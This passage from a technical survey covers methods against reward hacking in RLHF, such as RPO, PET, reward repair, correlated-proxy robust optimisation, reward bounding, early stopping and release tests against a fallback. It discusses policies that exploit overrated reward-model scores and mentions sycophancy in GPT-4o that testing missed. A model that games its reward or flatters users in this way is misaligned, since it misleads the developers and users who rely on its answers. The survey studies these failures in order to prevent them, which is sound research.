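Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the set of plausible rewards with a charge for fitting the comparisons badly. Write L(r) for the average prediction loss of reward r on the comparisons. Their policy maximises the lowest value, over all rewards r, of

η [V_r(π) − V_r(π_B) − β KL(π‖π0)] + L(r),

where π_B is a baseline policy and η sets the strength of the pessimism. A reward that makes the policy look worse than the baseline lowers the first term, but if it contradicts the comparisons it raises the second.

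Under some conditions on the reward models, this problem reduces to a simple change to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, by treating β ln(π(y)/π0(y)) as the policy's implied reward for answer y. Raising an answer's score under DPO therefore means making it more probable. The least favourable reward raises the scores of the baseline's answers, so regularised preference optimisation (RPO) adds to DPO an ordinary supervised loss that trains the policy to imitate those answers.

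The paper illustrates this with three answers worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which the first beat the second. A policy trained with DPO can fit that comparison perfectly by never giving the second answer, even if it gives the worthless third answer half the time. The supervised loss prevents this by making the preferred answer as probable as possible.

How much of the worst-case guarantee survives? Take the initial policy as the baseline. Its own score under the objective is the lowest achievable prediction loss, so the chosen policy's score can't be below that. Comparing this with the score under the true reward shows that the chosen policy can be worse than the baseline by at most

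[L(true reward) − lowest L] / η.

The experiments used an η of 0.005, so if the best-fitting reward's prediction loss were only 0.001 lower than the true reward's, the policy could be 0.2 worse than its baseline. A larger η reduces this possible shortfall but keeps the policy closer to the baseline.

The paper's theorem bounds how much worse the chosen policy can be than any policy that the comparisons cover. This bound shrinks as 1/√N with N comparisons, but its constants are large. With rewards spanning 2 points, 60,000 comparisons and a class of reward models whose complexity term (the logarithm of its effective size, with an allowance for confidence) is 100, the theorem allows the policy to be about 1.8 points worse than the baseline. A second result covers new prompts, with a bound that grows in proportion to how much more common any kind of prompt becomes. If urgent medical questions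 were ten times as common after deployment as in training, that bound would be ten times as large.

Liu and colleagues trained two models with about 7 billion parameters, using the preferred answers in the dataset as the baseline. GPT-4 judged 150 pairs of answers for each comparison. In the first series of models, RPO beat the starting model 79% of the time and DPO beat it 77% of the time. RPO beat DPO 56% of the time, which could be chance with only 150 pairs. RPO also scored higher on two public benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. But DPO was well above the starting model too, so these experiments don't show that the supervised loss can keep a policy from falling below the starting model.

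### A reward model trained to be pessimistic

Another approach changes the reward model's scores before policy training begins. PET, short for pessimistic reward fine-tuning, is the method of Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. It starts from an ordinary reward model and minimises

V_r(best-of-n under r) − V_r(reference policy) + a multiple of L(r).

At each step, the method draws n answers to a prompt, picks the one the current reward model scores highest, and lowers that answer's score relative to the reference policy's answers. The prediction loss limits this reduction when the lower score would contradict the annotators' comparisons. An overrated answer with little support in the data therefore loses its high score, while a good answer that annotators often preferred should keep most of its score. Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring answers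 directly, so the method doesn't need to train a new policy each time the reward model changes.

Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with a billion parameters. Another language model judged whether each policy's summaries beat human-written ones. The starting model's summaries won 25.6% of the time.

| Reward model used for PPO | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence without penalty |
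|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 193 |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114 |

Training on the ordinary reward model without a KL penalty left the policy far below its starting point. The same training with PET's reward model raised the win rate by about 15 percentage points, even though the policy moved far from where it began. The ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did almost as well, so PET's main benefit here was making training safe without the penalty. Combining PET with the penalty was too cautious and gave up nearly 5 points.

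PET also helped when the developer selected answers by best-of-n instead of training a policy. With 64 draws, PET had a win rate of 39.2%, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward model. On a film-review task, judged by the same model that had labelled the training data, PET with unpenalised PPO scored 98.3 and the starting model scored 89.6. RPO and plain DPO both beat the starting model on both tasks, but RPO scored lower than DPO (34.0% against 38.8% on summaries), so the supervised loss may have limited the improvement.

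The theorem for PET compares its best-of-n policy with any other best-of-n policy that the comparisons cover, assuming the reward model could represent the true reward. The result for unpenalised PPO is well outside what the theorem covers. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the policy it samples from, while the PPO policy's was 114, so PPO gave answers that best-of-n would almost never find.

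PET can therefore miss rare errors. In the medicines example with p = 10⁻⁴, a batch of 64 draws contains the bad answer about 0.6% of the time, so it would appear over many batches and PET could lower its score. With p = 10⁻⁸, it would almost certainly never appear in PET's batches, but PPO without a penalty could still reach it eventually. The summarisation result suggests that correcting the errors exposed by best-of-n also corrects many that PPO would reach, presumably because similar answers share features.

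### Repairing the reward with comparisons against the fallback

RPO and PET work with a fixed set of comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* collects new ones where the current policy has gone. The method begins with a reward that a person wrote and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, the developer:

1. trains a policy on the corrected reward;
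2. samples behaviour from that policy and from a reference policy;
3. asks people which they prefer;
4. refits the correction to all the preferences so far.

In the medicines example, the first round produces a policy that always gives the bad answer. Someone who knows the right dose prefers a refusal to that answer. The correction lowers the bad answer's score, so the second round produces a policy that always gives the good answer. The person prefers the good answer to a refusal, which agrees with the score, so the policy stops changing.

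A correction could also satisfy the same preference by raising the score of refusals above 1, but the policy would then always refuse. To avoid this, the loss function penalizes changes to the preferred behaviour's score when the original reward ranked a pair wrongly. It also penalizes changes to either score when the original ranking was right. Both penalties fade over the rounds, so the method can eventually correct underrated behaviour too. The emphasis on lowering scores matches the analysis by Shang and colleagues, in which overrated answers cause most of the harm.

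The paper proves that once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. For single answers, this holds because the policy gives only the answers with the highest corrected scores, people have compared those answers with all of the reference policy's, and the corrected scores agree with every comparison. The proof assumes that people make no mistakes and compare every pair of behaviours the two policies can produce. It doesn't show that the policy ever stops changing, and earlier rounds may produce policies much worse than the reference. It also doesn't establish how much better than the reference the final policy will be.

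A separate theorem limits the total regret over T rounds to roughly √T, but it applies to a version of the method with extra exploration, which the experiments didn't use. The experiments used the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering simulations described earlier, with three runs of each method and noisy preferences generated from the true reward. Policies trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy in all four. After the first round of preferences, no alternative did better than the repair method at any point, including learning a reward from scratch. The method matched or beat the alternatives even when its reference was a randomly initialised policy.

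But in the glucose simulation, training for longer on the final repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. The comparisons had covered only the policies that appeared during repair, and further training produced a different one. Each round also requires new human judgements and another training run. The method hasn't yet had a comparable test on language models.

### Guarding against every reward with the same correlation

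Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply the worst-case argument to the set of all rewards that have a given correlation ρ with the learned reward under a reference policy, here π0. The earlier paper *Correlated Proxies* used the same information to give a lower bound on the gain in true value. The newer method finds the exact worst case and trains the policy to maximise value under it.

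Let g be the policy's gain in learned reward over π0, in units of the learned reward's standard deviation, and let χ² be its chi-squared divergence from π0. The worst-case gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

ρg − √((1 − ρ²)(χ² − g²)).

The older bound penalized all of the policy's movement away from π0. Part of that movement is towards answers with higher learned reward, and the correlation already determines that part's value. The new formula subtracts that part, as g², and penalizes only the rest.

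With p = 0.01 in the medicines example, the correlation is 0.39. The best worst-case policy gives the good answer five times in six and the bad answer once in six. Its guaranteed gain over π0 is 0.21, which is also its true gain, while the older bound guarantees only 0.11 for the same policy. Maximising the older bound gives almost the same policy here, so the improvement is mainly in the gain the developer can guarantee.

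The policy is worth 0.25, about half of the best possible value. It can't move further towards the good answer because the same correlation also fits a reward in which the good answer is worth −0.07 and the bad one 1.83. When the bad answer's score was known to be unreliable, the policy could reach 0.485 from the same starting point. Much of the possible improvement is lost here because a single correlation doesn't identify which score is wrong.

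The guarantee also requires a sound value for ρ. Underestimating this correlation is safe for any policy that raises learned reward, because it only makes the formula more conservative. In the example, any assumed value up to about 0.96 leads to the same policy, and any higher value leads to the policy that always gives the bad answer. The older method's problem with samples that happen to contain no bad answers therefore remains.

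Liu and colleagues tried several values of ρ and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case score. The chosen ρ was 0.4 for language-model fine-tuning and between 0.3 and 0.9 in four simulations. Unlike the earlier experiments, this method doesn't use the true reward to make the choice. But the guarantee depends on the real correlation being at least as high as the assumed one, and a high worst-case score is no evidence that it is.

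Across the five settings, the new method had better worst-case scores than the chi-squared method from *Correlated Proxies* and was competitive with it on true reward. The better worst-case scores are expected, since the method trains directly for them. A more independent test used 1,000 random rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations. The new method's average reward was higher and varied less over a wide range of correlations. In the language-model setting, a reward-model ensemble (several reward models whose scores are combined) gave only a limited gain in true reward over the starting policy.

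A variant assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration. This narrows the set and shows which features a policy is most vulnerable to. The variant's advantage shrank when the test rewards used features absent from training.

Both versions need the reference policy to have some chance of doing anything the new policy does. Where it has none, the correlation places no lower limit on the reward. Some trained policies reached situations that the reference policy had no chance of reaching, and the paper excludes those runs from its worst-case scores and reports their frequency separately. This happened partly because of a poor estimate of how much more often the new policy reached each situation than the reference policy did. Training the estimator for longer made these visits much rarer. For single answers from a language model, the developer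 can calculate that ratio directly from the two models' probabilities.

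## Choosing a reward model and deciding when to stop

With any of these methods, a developer still has to choose a reward model and decide when to stop training. Most developers compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher score. Benchmarks such as RewardBench measure this accuracy on fixed sets of prompts and answers.

### What ranking accuracy leaves out

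A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on which pairs the test contains. In the medicines example, the reward model correctly scores the good answer above a refusal but wrongly scores the bad answer above both. Its accuracy is 33% on a test with one comparison of each pair, and 99.9% on pairs of different answers from the initial policy when p = 10⁻⁴. Whichever test is used, policy gradient without a penalty ends at the bad answer. Whether the policy becomes worse than its fallback before training stops depends on p, the penalty, the length of training and the fallback's value, none of which a fixed test set includes.

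Training results also show that a reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to the policy it produces. *R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but while one policy kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, the other's average score collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores tracked quality overall, but that a higher score didn't necessarily produce a better policy, and that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how three benchmarks ranked reward models with the results of PPO training, and found rank correlations from 0.03 to 0.37.

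Shang and colleagues tried to improve the measure by ignoring mistakes that training is unlikely to act on. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a test example as correct when

max r̂(rejected answers) < max{r̂(preferred answer), V̄},

where V̄ is an estimate of the initial policy's average learned reward on that prompt. Ordinary accuracy omits V̄. The new measure therefore excuses a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average, since policy gradient usually takes probability away from such answers. In the medicines example with p = 0.01, the average is 0.06. If the reward model gave a rude refusal 0.05 and a polite one 0, ordinary accuracy would count an error and harm-aware accuracy wouldn't.

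The measure also does not count some errors that matter. If the best answer scores −0.5 and a rejected one scores −0.4, both are below average and the example counts as correct, but training moves the policy away from the best answer.

Shang and colleagues tested the measure on four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each with RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using 13 different reward models and three runs per combination. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in ArmoRM's score better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were all below 0.4 and some were negative.

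Accuracy on RewardBench2, a newer version of the benchmark, was a much worse guide to a policy's gain than accuracy on examples from the training set. Shang and colleagues suggest that benchmarks often lack relevant prompts and answers, and that rankings contain only coarse information about true reward. They correlated accuracy with the size of each policy's gain, but even a perfect correlation would only rank the policies. It wouldn't show which were worse than a fallback such as a refusal or a previous release.

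### Slow improvement is not harm

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still improve a policy very slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, the variance of the learned reward over the answers a policy gives. If the common answers all have nearly the same score, their advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it ignores the size of the differences between scores.

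Their theorem gives a minimum time for an average reward to rise by a fixed amount. This minimum is of order v^(−1/3), where v is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. A reward model with a thousandth of the variance therefore has a minimum time ten times as long. The theorem holds for any reward function, including the true reward with its sign reversed, so low variance delays a fall in true value as well as a rise.

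That delay helps a policy that starts out better than its fallback, but a policy that starts out worse may still be worse when the training budget runs out, even though training did not make it worse.

Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with each of five learned reward models and with a sixth, which they made by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale, since multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold. The sixth reward model was perfectly accurate by ArmoRM's standard, but its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and ArmoRM's score rose significantly more slowly when the policy was trained with it. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in ArmoRM's score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the initial policy's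 own answers. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them built to show the effect of low variance, so they illustrate the pattern more than they measure its strength.

For the first couple of passes, training on some of the learned reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training on a learned reward model, ArmoRM's score levelled off sooner and could fall. The reward models most likely to cause this were accurate on other models' answers but not on the initial policy's. Accuracy therefore matters more the longer training lasts. In a second experiment with public reward models, the best choice depended on the initial policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

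In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer ambiguous factual questions, using reward models saved at many stages of their own training. Moderately accurate reward models produced policies with better relevance, factuality and completeness than the most accurate ones did. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models led to overfitting, but didn't isolate the cause.

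The result is hard to interpret because the study scored the policies with three further reward models that were about 70%, 78% and 71% accurate, within about a percentage point of the best reward models used in training. A reward model that is wrong on more than a fifth of comparisons can easily misplace the peak. The study also compares how good the policies became, so it gives developers no reason to think that a less accurate reward model is safer.

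### What a sample of initial answers can certify

A developer can learn more about the risk by sampling the initial policy and having experts read the answers. If p were 3 × 10⁻⁴, a sample of 10,000 answers would have about a 5% chance of containing no bad ones. A developer who finds none in 10,000 can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴. In the medicines example, the earlier threshold formula then gives a limit for β.

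| Initial answers checked, none bad | p is below | β must stay above | Best-of-N beats refusing up to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 0.18 | N = 135 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.098 | N = 1,350 |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.067 | N = 13,500 |

If p were at its limit, the policy at β = 0.098 could do no better than match refusing. A developer who chose β = 0.15 instead would have a policy worth at least 0.30, with the same confidence. Experts need to read only about 1,000 of the 10,000 answers. They can skip refusals and anything that scores below a refusal, because fine-tuning with a KL penalty makes lower-scoring answers rarer relative to refusals.

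The calculation assumes that the experts recognise every bad answer they see. If they catch only one in ten, the limit on p is ten times higher, and β must stay above 0.18. If they make the same mistake as the reward model and catch none, no sample, however large, limits p.

It also assumes the bad answer's score is known, but that score can't be estimated from a sample without bad answers. If the bad answer scored 2 instead of 1, the limit on β for the same sample would be about 0.29.

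When the 10,000 answers come from many prompts, the sample bounds only the average of p over those prompts. An average of 3 × 10⁻⁴ could mean that p is 3% on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest. At β = 0.098, the trained policy would then be worth 0.47 on most prompts, but on the rare ones it would give the bad answer 98% of the time and be worth −0.97. Its average value over all the prompts would still be 0.46. To protect a particular kind of prompt, the developer has to sample that kind separately.

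### Stopping before true value can fall

Stopping early is another way to limit how far a policy moves. Chen and colleagues interrupted training whenever the KL divergence passed a threshold. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives a stopping point from a limit on how wrong the reward model can be.

For single answers, their geometry is simple. A policy is a list of answer probabilities, and a reward function is a list of scores after subtracting their plain average. Each such list points in a direction. The angle θ between the learned and true rewards measures their disagreement, and at zero they rank all policies identically. Suppose the developer knows that the angle is at most θ, which must be below 90° for the rule to make sense. Some reward function within that angle makes policy π_B worse than policy π_A exactly when

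[V̂(π_B) − V̂(π_A)] / ‖π_B − π_A‖ < ‖r̂‖ sin θ.

The left side is the learned reward gained per unit of distance moved. This ratio is highest at first, when the policy can move straight in the direction of the learned reward. Once some answers reach zero probability, the policy has to turn, and it gains less reward per unit of distance. The developer stops before the first step for which the inequality holds. No step before that lowers value under any reward function within the angle, so true value can't have fallen.

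The inequality holds for any two policies, so a developer can also use the fallback as π_A. If the trained policy's gain in learned reward over the fallback is large enough relative to the distance between them, the trained policy is at least as good as the fallback under every reward function within the angle.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. Without early stopping, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. True reward never fell when the rule was used, but stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The experiments used the correct angle, which a developer would have to estimate. Overestimating it only makes training stop too soon, but underestimating it can allow as much harm as having no rule.

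The angle itself is a problem for language models because it gives every possible answer equal weight, however rare. In the medicines example, the angle is 131° whatever the value of p, so the rule can't certify any training. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 possible answers: 500 worth 0.5, 499 worth 0, and a single bad one worth −1 that the reward model scores as 1. The angle falls to about 14°. Starting from equal probabilities, the rule can certify a policy that spreads its probability evenly over at least 60 of the good answers, but not one that settles on a single good answer, which it can't distinguish from a policy that settles on the bad answer.

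Readers raised related objections under the blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. One argued that the serious failures happen when a proxy stops resembling the goal at all, and that assuming a small angle between the two excludes those cases. A co-author agreed that equal weighting is probably far from the situations a policy meets in practice, and that many of the rule's inputs are hard to estimate. Another commenter expected the rule to stop training too early to be useful, and a third pointed out that training a language model is probably very unlike the steepest ascent the theory describes.

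### Bounding the reward

Limiting the scores themselves needs no estimate of an angle. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO on UltraFeedback. When they raised the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1, the learned reward fell and the policy's answers won more comparisons. A ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. Their own method, PAR, replaces each score with

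σ(r̂(y) − r̂(reference answer)),

where the reference answer comes from the initial policy. By the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that the reward model assigns to people preferring the new answer. It always lies between 0 and 1, and it changes little once an answer scores well above the reference.

The table shows results after one pass through the training data, with another language model as the judge. Win rates are against the starting model and are adjusted for length.

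| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 4.56 |
| PPO, raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| PPO, reward clipped around a running average | 0% | 1.26 |
| PPO, reward rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67% | 4.88 |
| PPO, PAR | 71% | 5.06 |

The raw reward left the policy far below its starting point, but these runs used a KL penalty of only 0.005. The table doesn't include a run that combines the raw reward with the stronger penalty of 0.1, so it doesn't show how much PAR adds when the penalty is adequate. Clipping also limits the reward but failed completely, possibly because its limits rise with the policy's scores.

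Bounding the reward doesn't change the order of the answers, so an overrated answer that scored highest still scores highest. Bounding helps more when that score was more extreme. In the medicines example with p = 10⁻⁴ and a refusal as the reference, PAR raises the best true value achievable with any β from 0.37 to 0.39. If the bad answer scored 10 instead of 1, PAR would raise that value from about 0.055 to 0.13.

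Fu and colleagues report that PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so the exact stopping time mattered less. They also suggest stopping when the training reward levels off, because win rates were still high at that point. But in the medicines example with p = 0.01, the learned reward levels off at the middle-scoring answer whether that answer is good or slightly harmful, so a plateau is not evidence that the policy is better than refusing.

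Other stopping signals use more than the training reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model. In GPT-4 evaluations, the resulting policy did better than one trained with the same reward model and a KL penalty. *EvalStop* (2026) stops runs when scores on separate evaluations decline. In simulation, 98% of the runs it stopped involved reward hacking, and it stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. It has not yet been tested on real training runs.

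### A release test against the fallback

Using a score to choose a checkpoint makes that score less reliable as evidence of the checkpoint's quality. Suppose ten checkpoints are all as good as the fallback, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05. The highest-scoring one will look about 0.08 better than the fallback, on average, by luck. The final test therefore needs new human judgements on prompts that were not used to train the reward model, set β or choose when to stop.

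The trained policy and the fallback both answer each prompt. Judges who can recognise a bad answer score both answers without knowing which is which. The developer subtracts the fallback's score from the trained policy's score on each prompt, averages the differences, and releases the trained policy only if the lower end of the confidence interval for that average is above zero.

Judges should say how much better or worse an answer is, because a policy can win most of its comparisons and still do serious harm. In the medicines example, a policy that gives the good answer 65% of the time and the bad one 35% wins 65% of its comparisons with a refusal, yet its average value is −0.025. Larger samples are needed when bad answers are rare but very harmful. Suppose the trained policy gains 0.4 per answer on average, a single bad answer would lose 20, and the judges find none. If they have checked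 fewer than about 150 answers, they can't rule out a rate of bad answers high enough to cancel the gain.

The developer should repeat the comparison for each type of prompt. In the example where p was 3% on one prompt in a hundred, a test on 1,000 random prompts would include only about ten dangerous ones, and the policy would pass easily on average. The types should include urgent requests, where refusing does harm, and prompts that check for failures that testers suspect or that earlier tests missed, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy in GPT-4o.

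When there are many types, requiring the policy to pass on every one will often reject a real improvement. If there are 20 types and each test has a 90% chance of recognising an improvement, a policy that is better on all 20 would pass every test only 12% of the time. The developer could instead use the trained policy on the types that pass and the fallback on the rest. But if the policy were slightly worse on all 20 types, tests with a 5% error rate would wrongly pass at least one of them up to 64% of the time. Reducing the error rate for each type to 0.25% lowers that chance to about 5%, but requires more judgements per type. Users keep the fallback on types that are too rare to collect enough judgements.
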